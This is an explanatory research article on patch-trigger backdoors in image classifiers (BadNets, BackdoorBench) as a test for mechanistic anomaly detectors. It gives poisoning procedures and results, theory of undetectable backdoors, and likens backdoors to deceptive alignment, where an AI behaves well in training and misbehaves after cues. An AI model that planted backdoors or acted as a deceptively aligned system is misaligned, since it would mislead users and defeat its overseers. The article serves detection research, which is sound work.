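# Patch-trigger backdoors as an easy test for mechanistic anomaly detectors

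## What the test asks of a detector

A patch-trigger backdoor is a hidden behaviour that makes an image classifier give a label chosen by an attacker whenever a small fixed pattern of pixels appears in a picture. The classifier works normally on other pictures. Security researchers have studied these backdoors since 2017, and AI safety researchers have since adopted them as a test for mechanistic anomaly detectors, which flag outputs that a neural network produces through unusual internal processes. Detectors tend to score close to perfect on this test. The value of such a score depends on what the detector had to do and what it had to work with.

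### Classifiers, backdoors and patches

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list, such as airplane, ship or frog. The label with the highest probability is its answer. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute these probabilities in a series of layers. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), one of the first papers on backdoors, describes layer i with the equation aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), where aᵢ₋₁ is the list of numbers that the previous layer produced (for the first layer, the pixels themselves), wᵢ and bᵢ are weights and biases learned in training, and φ is a simple non-linear function that acts on each number separately. The numbers in aᵢ are the layer's activations, the network's intermediate results for a particular picture. Many detectors work from these activations.

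*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses the label "airplane" to illustrate the problem. A classifier may give that label because the picture shows wings and sky, or because somebody trained it to answer "airplane" whenever a small checkerboard appears. In the second case, it also labels a photograph of a frog "airplane" if the checkerboard is in one corner, and the label alone does not show which cause produced it.

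The checkerboard is the trigger, the input feature that activates the backdoor. It is a patch trigger because it is a small fixed pattern in one part of the image. "Airplane" is the target class, the label that the model gives to images with the trigger. An attacker usually plants a backdoor by adding the trigger to some of the training images and changing their labels to the target class. The poisoning rate is the share of training images altered this way. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images from other classes that the trained model assigns to the target class. The ASR excludes images of airplanes because a model with no backdoor would label them "airplane" too.

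A useful backdoor also has to be hard to notice. Gu and colleagues assume a customer who checks the model's accuracy on some private images before accepting it, so the attacker needs a model that does well on ordinary images and fails only on triggered ones. Their example is a street-sign classifier that labels a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when the stop sign has a particular sticker on it.

Not all triggers are patches. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) distinguishes simple input patterns, such as a white square, from invisible triggers that attackers make with complex transformations of the image. But in *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that most evaluations used simple, visible patches.

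### The detection task

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) means flagging outputs that a model produces through internal processes unlike those it uses on trusted inputs. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* (Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels, 2024) turns this into a task with a model, trusted inputs on which the model's behaviour is assumed to be normal, and untrusted inputs on which it may be normal or anomalous. The detector has to sort the untrusted inputs into normal and anomalous.

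The detector's builder gets the model and a sample of trusted inputs, called the trusted set. The builder may also get untrusted inputs, but without labels showing which are anomalous. Most of the difficulty comes from the missing labels, because with them the builder could train a second classifier to recognise anomalies, which is ordinary supervised learning. In the airplane example, the trusted set contains clean pictures, and the untrusted inputs include both clean pictures and pictures with the checkerboard. The detector has to give the checkerboard pictures higher scores although its builder does not know that checkerboards matter. Keenan and colleagues also assume that the builder knows nothing about the training data or the training process.

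The trusted set can be small. *TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports near-perfect detection of backdoored images with five clean examples per class.

Detectors differ in what they compare with the trusted set. An activation-based detector scores how unusual an input's activations are. A common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the mean of the trusted activations, measured in units of their spread in each direction. An attribution-based detector scores what an output depends on, such as regions of the picture, components inside the network or examples in the trusted set. Both kinds use a measurable stand-in for "unusual reasons" because, as Jenner and colleagues acknowledge, an anomalous mechanism has no generally accepted formal definition.

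### The diamond and the cameras

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works mainly on AI alignment theory, developed the task from an earlier problem. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system is a predictor, a network that takes a camera feed and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions keep the diamond safe, but others let it disappear and tamper with the camera so that the footage still shows a diamond.

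To predict the faked footage correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering in some form. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report such facts. One could train it to answer questions about the diamond in situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. But the model might learn to report either what is happening in the vault or what a person would conclude from the video. These two solutions give identical answers in every training example but different answers when the tampering is too clever for people to notice.

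In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Paul Christiano proposed a way around this, based on joint work with Mark Xu. Researchers collect situations in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault. They then find an explanation, in terms of the network's weights and the kind of input it receives, of why the network predicts a diamond in these cases. When a new input also leads the network to predict a diamond, the detector checks whether the same explanation covers it and flags the input if it does not. The network never has to answer a question about the vault.

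Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, whereas Christiano wants to detect inputs that the model handles unusually. A model may process a strange picture in its normal way, or an innocuous-looking one in an abnormal way. Unusual processing isn't necessarily harmful, either. If the trusted examples contain no attempted robberies, a detector might flag a new defence of the diamond along with the tampering.

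### Why researchers plant backdoors

Nobody has a labelled set of cases in which real AI systems tampered with cameras. A backdoor provides labels because the experimenter chooses which pictures carry the trigger, and so knows which ones the detector should flag. These labels are reliable only when the backdoor works. If the model still calls the frog a frog despite the checkerboard, it may well have produced that output normally. The Alignment Research Center proposal lists backdoor detection as the first of its experimental problems because two clearly different mechanisms drive the model's behaviour, it is easy to tell whether a method works, and even very tiny models will do.

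Backdoors also resemble deceptive alignment, one of the dangers that motivate the research. A deceptively aligned AI system would perform well in training and misbehave once it found clues that training was over. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* (2024) treats those clues as a kind of trigger, except that ordinary training, rather than an attacker, would have produced the behaviour.

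Christiano suggested a demanding version of the test in which the defender must commit to a detection method before the attacker decides how to insert the backdoor, so the attacker can design the backdoor to defeat that method. A standard patch-trigger test is easier because the experimenter inserts a checkerboard or white-square backdoor in the usual way and doesn't try to make the network's activations look normal.

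### Flagging an input, judging a model, recovering a trigger

"Backdoor detection" can mean any of three jobs, and results on one are weak evidence about the others. A MAD detector receives a model and a particular input, and must judge whether that input sets off the backdoor. Le and colleagues compare this to a firewall for a model already in use. The second job is to decide whether a model contains a backdoor, with no suspicious input to examine. The third is to recover the trigger by working out from the model alone what the checkerboard looks like.

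Methods that check a model for a backdoor often also recover the trigger. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes one such method, Neural Cleanse. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for a small change to the pixels that pushes images into that class. If one class needs a far smaller change than the others, the method reports a backdoor and offers that change as a guess at the trigger. It works well on patches but can miss triggers that spread across the whole image.

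Flagging inputs should be much easier, because the input already contains the trigger and the defender only needs to recognise it. Christiano expected the difference in difficulty to be very large, and theory supports the distinction. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed in 2022 that an attacker can use a digital signature scheme to plant a backdoor that no defender with realistic computing power can find by studying the model, even with full access to its weights. That result applies to defenders who have no particular input to check.

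*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker picks a function f, and a trigger x\* is then chosen at random. The attacker builds a second function f\* that differs from f on x\* and on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with x\*, and has to tell which. With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is small compared with 1/VC, where VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how many examples it takes to learn a function of the same type as f.

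The defender can win by training several fresh models on small samples of the suspect model's behaviour, taking their vote on the input in question, and flagging the input if the vote differs from the suspect model's answer. The samples rarely include inputs on which f and f\* disagree, so the fresh models end up close to the original function.

However, having the input is not always enough to detect a backdoor. Christiano and colleagues also prove that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can hide a backdoor in a Boolean circuit so well that a defender with limited computing time does barely better than guessing, even when given the trigger. A backdoor that a network learned from poisoned images has no comparable protection against detection.

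Everything that follows concerns flagging inputs. A detector that does this perfectly may still be useless for vetting a model before anyone has attacked it.

### One input at a time, or a whole batch

In a 2024 research update, the non-profit research group EleutherAI distinguishes two settings for MAD. In online detection, the detector learns only from the trusted set and then scores each new input as it arrives. In offline detection, it can also use a whole batch of untrusted inputs, still without labels for the anomalies. The offline setting can be easier when many inputs in the batch are anomalous in the same way, because together they form a pattern that isn't visible in a single input. The terms have another meaning in the security literature, where Abad and colleagues call a defence online if it runs while the model is in use and offline if it runs separately, for example on the training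 data.

In both settings the usual metric is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Suppose a detector gives three clean pictures the scores 1, 2 and 4, and two checkerboard pictures the scores 3 and 9. The checkerboard picture scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 3 against 4, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Only the order of the scores matters, so raising the 9 to 900 would change nothing, while raising the 3 to 5 would bring the AUROC to a perfect 1.0. Random scores give 0.5 on average. A result is saturated when good and mediocre detectors all get an AUROC so close to 1.0 that it can no longer separate them.

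EleutherAI's experiments give an idea of how much the setting can matter. The group trained language models to answer questions accurately when one set of names appeared in the prompt and by an unreliable rule of thumb when another set did. Averaged over its datasets, the best online detector reached an AUROC of 0.87 and the best offline detector 0.94. The two detectors also used different scoring formulas, so the batch may not account for the whole gap, and the experiments didn't cover image models. But EleutherAI suggested that offline detection might be easier because the models had a single unusual way of answering. That explanation applies at least as well to a patch-trigger test, where every anomalous picture carries the same patch and nearly all of them get the same label. Detectors compared on such a test should therefore run in the same setting.

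## Planting a patch trigger and checking that it works

Before a detector can run, the experimenter needs a classifier with a working backdoor, a trusted set that defines normal behaviour, and a test set. Most experiments follow the same steps:

1. Choose a patch, its position, the target class and the poisoning rate.
2. Paste the patch into that share of the training images and change their labels to the target class.
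3. Train the network on the mixed data in the ordinary way.
4. Measure the model's accuracy on clean test images and its ASR on triggered ones.
5. Divide images that the model has never seen into a trusted set and a test set, and paste the patch into copies of the test images.

None of this is difficult, but planting the backdoor badly or dividing the images carelessly can make a detector's score meaningless. These mistakes are easy to miss because the experiment still produces a score.

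### The BadNets experiments

The method comes from Gu and colleagues, whose paper also gave the attack its usual name, BadNets. They began with MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and a simple network that classifies 99.5% of them correctly after normal training. They used two triggers, a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner and a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. They checked that this corner is always dark in the original images, so no clean digit could set off the backdoor by accident.

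To poison the data, they picked training images at random, made copies with the trigger and a false label, and added the copies to the training set. The originals stayed in, so the network trained on each chosen digit both with its true label and with the trigger and a false label. (Later experiments often overwrite the chosen images instead.) They then retrained the network. In some cases they had to adjust the step size and batch size to make the training error converge.

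A single-target attack makes the network label triggered images of one digit as another digit. There are 90 such pairs, and Gu and colleagues tried them all with the single-pixel trigger. In every case, the network failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered images, and its error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the normal network's. They also tried an all-to-all attack, which makes the network label each triggered digit as the next one, so that a triggered 3 is labelled 4. This attack requires the network to recognise the digit as well as the trigger, but the average error on triggered images was only 0.56%.

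They then moved to photographs of US traffic signs, which their network sorted into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The triggers were three stickers about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a bomb and a flower. Gu and colleagues pasted them digitally onto the signs, scaled to fit each one. The backdoored networks classified stop signs as speed-limit signs 90.3% of the time with the yellow square, 94.2% with the bomb and 93.7% with the flower. The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph is little evidence of how reliable the attack is outdoors, but it shows that a backdoor trained with digital stickers can respond to a physical one.

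Average accuracy is also not enough to check a backdoored model, because it can hide a larger drop in one class. In the traffic-sign results, the bomb-sticker backdoor lowered average accuracy on clean signs only from 90.0% to 87.1%, but it lowered accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the target class, from 88.3% to 76.3%. This matters for detection because a detector learns what normal processing looks like from clean images, including those of the target class.

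A trigger can also cause mistakes without any backdoor. When Gu and colleagues gave signs with the yellow square to a normally trained network, its average accuracy dropped from 90.0% to 82.0%. The square may have covered useful parts of the sign or made it look unfamiliar. Running the triggered images through a clean model shows how many of the wrong labels would occur without the backdoor.

### The usual setup today

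Most current experiments use small colour photographs instead of digits. The most common dataset is CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, each image 32 by 32 pixels. The target class is often class 0, "airplane".

Many researchers take their settings or trained models from BackdoorBench, a public collection of attacks and defences. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes 20 attacks and 32 defences. Its evaluations cover four datasets: CIFAR-10, the similar CIFAR-100 (100 classes), the traffic-sign collection GTSRB (43 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). They use four network architectures and poisoning rates of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%. The most common architecture is PreAct-ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network that labels 93.65% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly after training on clean data.

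BackdoorBench's version of BadNets uses a pure white square, three pixels by three, in the bottom right corner with no margin. The supplement to the original conference paper, *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022), gives the other settings: class 0 as the target for images of every class, and 100 passes through the training data on CIFAR-10. It also reports how the result depends on the poisoning rate:

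| Poisoning rate | Altered training images | Accuracy on clean images | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 93.61% | 1.23% |
| 0.5% | 250 | 93.76% | 50.06% |
| 1% | 500 | 93.14% | 74.73% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 92.64% | 88.74% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 91.32% | 95.03% |

Altering 50 images does not produce a working backdoor. The ASR of 1.23% is about what ordinary classification errors, such as mistaking a bird for an airplane, would produce. The ASR rises steeply as more images are altered, but it is still below 90% at a poisoning rate of 5%, and raising it to 95% lowers clean accuracy by more than two points.

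The poisoning rate alone doesn't determine whether the backdoor works. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images, Wu and colleagues got an ASR of 75.86% with a rate of 0.1%. That rate is roughly 1,300 altered images rather than 50, so the number of altered images may matter more than their share, although the two datasets differ in other ways.

Patch size also matters. At 10% poisoning on CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues found an ASR of 64.61% for a single white pixel, 90.23% for a two-by-two square, 95.03% for three by three and 97.87% for five by five. Clean accuracy also rose with patch size, from 88.81% to 93.24%. The single pixel did far worse on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, probably because many photographs already have a white pixel in the corner. The same "trigger" would then appear in training with both true and false labels, so the network couldn't learn either rule cleanly.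 The check that Gu and colleagues made on their dark corners is therefore worth repeating for any new patch and dataset.

### Checking that the network learned the backdoor

When the ASR is well below 100%, the backdoor fails on some of the triggered pictures, but they are still wrongly labelled as anomalous. A good mechanistic detector should give those pictures low scores, which lowers its AUROC.

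Suppose that the backdoor works on a share *a* of the triggered images and that the model handles the rest exactly like clean ones. An ideal detector ranks the first group above every clean image and can do no better than chance on the second. Its AUROC is then *a* + (1 − *a*)/2, or (1 + *a*)/2. If the backdoor works half the time, the ideal detector gets 0.75. A detector that only recognises white squares could get 1.0 on the same data, so the test would rank it above the ideal detector.

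Partly learned backdoors are common in vision transformers, which cut an image into squares and learn how the squares relate to one another. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček et al., 2026) reports that some BackdoorBench transformers trained with 1% poisoning had an ASR of only about 40 to 70%. For BadNets on CIFAR-100, the ASR was 39.5% at 1% poisoning, 78.7% at 5% and 85.8% at 10%. By the formula above, an ideal detector would get an AUROC of only about 0.70 on the BadNets model with 1% poisoning.

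Transformers can learn patch triggers well under other conditions. Wu and colleagues report that the BadNets attack had a 94.11% attack success rate on a transformer trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the training data poisoned. But a setting that works for one architecture or dataset may fail for another, so the experimenter has to measure the attack success rate of each model.

One remedy is to set a minimum ASR. Karayalçin and colleagues excluded models with an ASR below 90% from their main averages. Another remedy is to remove the individual inputs on which the backdoor failed. Keenan and colleagues did this in their language model experiments, keeping only triggered prompts that produced the backdoor response and clean prompts that did not. In one model at an early stage of training, only 48% of the triggered prompts passed this filter. Filtering corrects the labels, but it may also leave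 only the inputs on which the trigger has the strongest effect, which could be the easiest to detect. Researchers who filter should report how many inputs they removed.

An attack's success also depends on chance, especially at low poisoning rates. Wu and colleagues note that it often varies a lot between repetitions because each run poisons a different random selection of images. When they compared four ways of selecting the images, the choice made a clear difference at 1% poisoning and little difference at 10%. A result from a single lightly poisoned model could therefore depend heavily on which 500 images happened to carry the patch.

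### Building the trusted and test sets

Triggered images that already belong to the target class should stay out of both the ASR and the detector's test set, because when a model labels a picture of an airplane "airplane", we can't tell whether the backdoor was at work. If the target class is airplane on CIFAR-10, a tenth of the test images already belong to it, so including them would give even a model with no backdoor an ASR of about 10%.

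Keenan and colleagues' division of the CIFAR-10 test images is a useful model. They put 5,000 of the 10,000 images into the test set and made triggered copies of the 4,500 that were not airplanes. Each triggered image is therefore paired with its clean original, so the detector can't succeed just because one group happens to contain stranger images. They split the other 5,000 between the trusted set and a second set of clean images that their attribution method needs. Accuracy and ASR on the reduced test set were within one percentage point of their values on the full one.

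Even with this arrangement, a detector can do well just by checking the model's label. The clean pictures come from all ten classes, but the model labels nearly all the triggered ones "airplane". If the backdoor works every time, a detector that gives a high score to every picture labeled "airplane" and a low score to the rest gets an AUROC of about 0.95. This is because the triggered pictures score higher than the nine-tenths of clean pictures that have other labels and tie with the remaining tenth. Comparing the triggered pictures only with clean pictures that the model also labels "airplane" removes this advantage.

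The trusted images should be ones that the model did not train on, which is why Keenan and colleagues took theirs from the test data. Networks fit their training images more closely than new ones. For example, Wu and colleagues examined a CIFAR-10 model, poisoned with a different attack, that correctly labelled 99% of a sample of clean training images, whereas a clean model of this type correctly labels 93.65% of new images. If the trusted set consists of training images, a detector may learn to treat unfamiliar images as anomalous and flag clean test images along with triggered ones. If the clean images used to test the detector come from the training data and the triggered ones do not, the detector can look better than it is, because it can separate the two groups without responding to the backdoor.

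The trusted set must also be free of triggers. Keenan and colleagues measured the effect of triggers in the trusted set, using a CIFAR-10 model whose trigger is a faint picture blended into the whole image. With a clean trusted set, one version of their detector had an AUROC of 0.997. This fell to 0.988 when 1% of the trusted images carried the trigger, and to 0.878 at 5%. Images with a trigger the model had not learned made almost no difference, as expected, because the model processes them normally. The experiment covers only one model and one attack, so other detectors may be more sensitive.

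Every detector can use these same sets. *cupbearer*, a Python library for mechanistic anomaly detection, makes comparing detectors easier by providing a common interface for tasks and detectors.

### Ready-made models and their problems

Training many backdoored models takes time, but BackdoorBench offers ones that are already trained. Each download contains the poisoned training data, the poisoned test data and the backdoored model, according to the project's code repository, SCLBD's *BackdoorBench*. Shared models also make results easier to compare, since two groups can test their detectors on the same network.

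But the published figures for these models are not always right. Keenan and colleagues could not reproduce the success rates that BackdoorBench reports for BadNets, so they left the attack out of their evaluation. They don't give a cause for the discrepancy. The omission limits what their image results show about patches, because BadNets is the standard patch-trigger attack. Most of the seven remaining attacks spread the trigger across the image. One exception is TrojanNN, which uses a patch whose pattern the attacker optimises to activate particular neurons.

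Keenan and colleagues also found that BackdoorBench's public leaderboard lists the same clean accuracy and ASR at a 0.1% poisoning rate as at 1% for BadNets and two other attacks on Tiny ImageNet. They think this is a data entry error, and the figures are unlikely to match by chance because ASR usually changes a lot between those rates. For two further attacks, they could not recover the triggered images because the download lacked files needed to process them.

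A wrong ASR also distorts the scores of the defences. BackdoorBench rates a defence by its defence effectiveness rate (DER), which rewards a fall in ASR and penalises a fall in clean accuracy:

DER = (max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1) / 2

A defence that changes nothing gets a DER of 0.5. One that lowers the ASR from 95% to 5% without reducing accuracy gets 0.95, but if the true ASR before the defence was only 75%, it should have got 0.85. The DER and the AUROC measure different things, so a detector with a DER of 0.95 is not necessarily as good as one with an AUROC of 0.95.

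Experimenters can still use the ready-made models despite these faults, because each download includes the data needed to check the model. Remeasuring clean accuracy and ASR takes one pass through the test images. If the results differ from the published figures, experimenters should use the new measurements and report the discrepancy.

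## What the network learns from a patch

When an experimenter pastes a checkerboard onto pictures of frogs and ships and labels them "airplane", the network's ordinary features predict the wrong label. The network can fit the new labels only by responding to the checkerboard, which is easy to learn because it has the same pixels in the same place every time. The response must also be strong enough to outweigh everything else in the picture. As a result, a patch trigger usually has a large and consistent effect on the activations.

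### Why the network ties the label to the patch

The clean pictures help the network learn the backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Homeopathic Learning* with a small network they had already trained to classify MNIST digits. They fine-tuned it on 500 digits from 0 to 4 that had a white patch in the bottom right corner and the false label 7, and on unpatched, correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. The network could fit this data by learning either that the patch means 7 or that digits from 0 to 4 now count as 7s.

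To find out which it had learned, the researchers put the patch on test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network labelled only 9.8% of them as 7. This share rose to 60.5% when the training data also included 9,000 unpatched digits from 0 to 4 with correct labels. Adding the same number of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it from 9.8% to 6.2%, so the network needed to see the same digits with and without the patch, not just more data.

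Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients. Their model has one input feature for the task and one for the trigger. After training on n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the trigger alone brings out a share L of the trained behaviour:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The penalty acts like extra examples without the behaviour, of which *a* contain only the task feature and *c* contain only the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 0.03 with no clean examples and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching ones. These values are meant for language models, but the reasoning carries over to images. A standard patch-trigger experiment has plenty of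 matching clean examples. At 10% poisoning on CIFAR-10, for instance, there are nine clean pictures for every poisoned one.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, worked out mathematically what poisoning adds to a very small network. Their network computes

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

and chooses between two labels by the sign of f. The squared term responds to a particular pattern u. After training on clean data, β is zero, so the network makes no use of this term. Suppose an attacker then adds a trigger to a share π of one class and flips the labels. If the trigger is unrelated to the features that separate the classes, β becomes non-zero and grows in proportion to πA², where A is the strength of the trigger relative to the natural variation in the data. A triggered input also makes the squared term itself about A², so the total push towards the target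 class is proportional to πA⁴.

In a linear model, the push is proportional only to πA². An attacker who poisons 100 times fewer images would need a trigger 10 times stronger against the linear model, but only about 3.2 times stronger against the network with the squared term. The theory assumes that u already matches the trigger as well as possible. When Seddik and Seddik also trained u, its overlap with the trigger reached between 0.6 and 0.95 of the maximum. Their main tests on image data used a trigger spread across the whole picture, so they support the general mechanism more than any claim about patches.

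Networks often learn such a simple rule early in training. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), the training loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones for all nine attacks tested, including BadNets. Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern in most of their experiments. In some of their BadNets runs, the loss fell more slowly on poisoned images, but the models still ended with a high ASR.

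### Weak in the pixels, strong in the activations

A three-by-three square covers less than 1% of a CIFAR-10 image. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, tested whether such small marks stand out more after the network has processed them. They used a single coloured pixel, an X or an L as the trigger. After training, they took all the images labelled as the target class, found the direction in which the images' activations varied most, and measured how far each image's activations lay along it.

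In a sample of 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images, this measure clearly separated the two groups in a late layer. The same calculation on the raw pixels did not separate them, even when the researchers turned off the random flips and shifts that move the mark around during training. They argue that training favours features that amplify the mark, because the mark alone strongly indicates the label.

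The separation is easy to miss unless the activations are measured along the right direction. The two groups overlapped substantially in the overall size of their activations, and a random direction did not separate them well either. In one experiment, adding airplanes labelled "bird" to the real birds shifted the mean activation by only 6.2, compared with a mean length of about 79. But the largest singular value, which measures spread along the main direction of variation, rose from 1,194 to 1,613. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance can pick up this kind of change.

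*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) compared BadNets with nine other attacks on an 18-layer convolutional network. For each channel (a group of neurons that share a filter) in the last convolutional layer, the researchers measured how much more the trigger changed the activations in the backdoored model than in a clean one. They multiplied this ratio by an estimate of the channel's influence on later layers to get a score. BadNets had the highest average score on two datasets and the second highest on the other two. On CIFAR-10 with 0.3% poisoning, it scored 23.1, compared with 3.9 for Blended, an attack that mixes a faint picture into the whole image.

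The comparison also included Adap-Patch, a patch attack designed to weaken the association between the trigger and the target class. With 0.3% poisoning on CIFAR-10, its ASR was still 92.2%. But its silhouette score, which is higher when poisoned and clean activations form two distinct clusters, was only 0.05, compared with 0.355 for BadNets. Adap-Patch also trains with fainter patches, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, the result suggests that much of the trace comes from reliably pairing a fixed patch with a fixed label, rather than from the patch itself.

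### Filters and neurons dedicated to the trigger

Gu and colleagues found the first evidence of where a network stores a patch backdoor by looking inside their own BadNets. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. In the first layer of the MNIST networks, some filters appeared to be dedicated to the trigger, whether it was a single pixel or a pattern of pixels. The researchers identified these filters by eye, which is weaker evidence than switching them off and measuring the effect.

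They found no such filters in the traffic-sign networks. They think this is partly because the signs, and therefore the stickers, appear at many sizes and angles, so the network may have to build its sticker detector over several layers. When they averaged the activations of the last convolutional layer over clean and triggered images, they found three groups of neurons that were active only when the sticker was present. The sticker had no visible effect on the average activations of the other neurons.

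In both cases, the same trigger could lead to different labels. The MNIST networks had learned the all-to-all attack, in which the false label depends on the digit, and the traffic-sign network had learned to give triggered signs a random wrong label. Evidently, a network can develop neurons specific to a patch just because the patch makes the usual answer wrong.

Gu and colleagues then tested whether the three groups of neurons caused the misbehaviour. They imagined a user who downloads the backdoored US network and adapts it to Swedish signs by retraining only the last, fully connected layers on clean Swedish images. The trigger neurons are in the earlier layers, so they survive, and the researchers confirmed that they still responded to the trigger. Before the retraining, the researchers multiplied the input weights of these neurons by a factor of up to 100:

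| Factor | Accuracy on clean Swedish signs | Accuracy on triggered Swedish signs | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 61.6% | 13.3 |
| 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% | 21.6 |
| 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% | 23.2 |
| 50 | 62.4% | 34.3% | 28.1 |
| 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% | 28.6 |

A Swedish network made from a clean US network had a gap of only 2.5 points, with 72.7% accuracy on clean signs and 70.2% on triggered ones. Amplifying a few neurons therefore made the backdoor much more harmful, which is good evidence that they help to cause it. But accuracy on clean signs also fell by 15.5 points. If the neurons had been completely inactive on clean images, amplifying their inputs should have had little effect on that accuracy. They probably respond weakly or occasionally to clean signs, and averaging over many images can hide this.

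### A trigger direction in vision transformers

A vision transformer represents each square of the image as a list of numbers called a token. It computes its answer from an additional classification token, which collects information from the others. Features in a transformer often correspond to directions across many neurons rather than single neurons, so Karayalçin and colleagues looked for a direction that represents the trigger.

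They made a triggered copy x_t of each image x in a sample of the training data. At each layer l, they then took the average difference between the activations of the two versions:

rˡ = (1/N) Σ (x_tˡ − xˡ)

Here N is the number of pairs, and xˡ stands for the activations of x at layer l. Both versions in a pair show the same frog or ship, so much of the picture's content cancels out, leaving the average effect of the trigger. The calculation requires knowing the trigger, so it is a research tool rather than a practical defence.

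To test whether the direction controls the backdoor, the researchers added it to the activations of clean images and subtracted it from those of triggered ones. They averaged the results over 33 models with an ASR of at least 90%. When they added the direction to all tokens, the models gave the target label to 93.7% of clean images. Subtracting it restored the original label for 53.8% of triggered images, up from 2.1%. The direction was better at switching the backdoor on than off, although the researchers did not tune the strength of the intervention.

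They also removed the direction from the network's weights. For every weight matrix W that writes to the tokens, they computed

W_new = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

where r̂ is the direction from the layer at which steering improved most over the layer before. This stops these matrices from writing anything along r̂. The average ASR fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images only fell from 82.8% to 82.0%. The share of triggered images with the correct label rose to 64.7%. It stayed below clean accuracy at least partly because the trigger distorts the image.

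The 33 models cover several kinds of trigger, so these averages are not specific to patches. They also leave out the BadNets models trained on CIFAR-100, which all had an ASR below 90%. The method worked on those models too. In the one with 5% poisoning, the ASR fell from 78.7% to zero and accuracy on triggered images rose from 18.7% to 80.7%, while accuracy on clean images barely changed.

But the direction can contain more than the trigger. The network labels the triggered copies "airplane" and most of the originals something else, so in later layers the difference between them also includes evidence for "airplane". Karayalçin and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting a late-layer direction might stop the model from ever predicting the target class. Removing the direction from the weights seems to have done this to a CIFAR-100 model with a TrojanNN patch. Its ASR fell from 99.7% to zero,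 but its recall, apparently the share of genuine target-class images that it recognised, also fell from 90% to zero. The removal was much more specific to the trigger in a Tiny ImageNet model with a TrojanNN patch, where the ASR fell from 99.8% to 0.8% and recall only from 92% to 88%.

### From the image tokens to the classification token

Steering at different layers shows where the network holds information about the trigger. For patches and other fixed patterns, adding the steering direction to all tokens works from the earliest layers. Adding it to the classification token alone has almost no effect in the earliest layers, then becomes effective over two or three layers. The information therefore starts in the image tokens, and the network moves it to the classification token in later layers.

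Less visible triggers, such as WaNet's slight warping of the whole image, reach the classification token earlier. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that the network can detect such a distortion in each token separately, while a patch needs a detector tied to its position. They found a similar contrast in two other types of vision transformer trained on Tiny ImageNet. Steering the classification token, or the average token in the design that lacks one, worked only in the last few layers for BadNets but from around the middle of the network for WaNet. An anomaly detector that reads only the classification token in an early layer would therefore probably miss a patch already present in the image tokens.

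The network's early response to a patch is also hard to produce without the patch. Karayalçin and colleagues made models mislabel clean images by changing each pixel by at most 8/255. Changes this small can imitate WaNet's subtle warp but not BadNets' bright square. For WaNet, the changes that led to the target label also moved the activations along the trigger direction in the middle layers. For BadNets, the movement was weaker and occurred only in the final layers, where it may just reflect the new label.

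### When a patch is not the easiest trigger to detect

Karayalçin and colleagues also tried to detect backdoored transformers from their weights alone. The last layer of the network has a row of weights cᵢ for each class i, which defines the direction that counts as evidence for that class. If a backdoor creates a shortcut, the early layers might write directly in the target class's direction. The method therefore computes |cᵢᵀW| for the output weights W of the first few layers and adds up all the values above a threshold t to get a score sᵢ for each class. It then compares the two highest scores:

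Z = (s_top − s_second) / max(σ, t)

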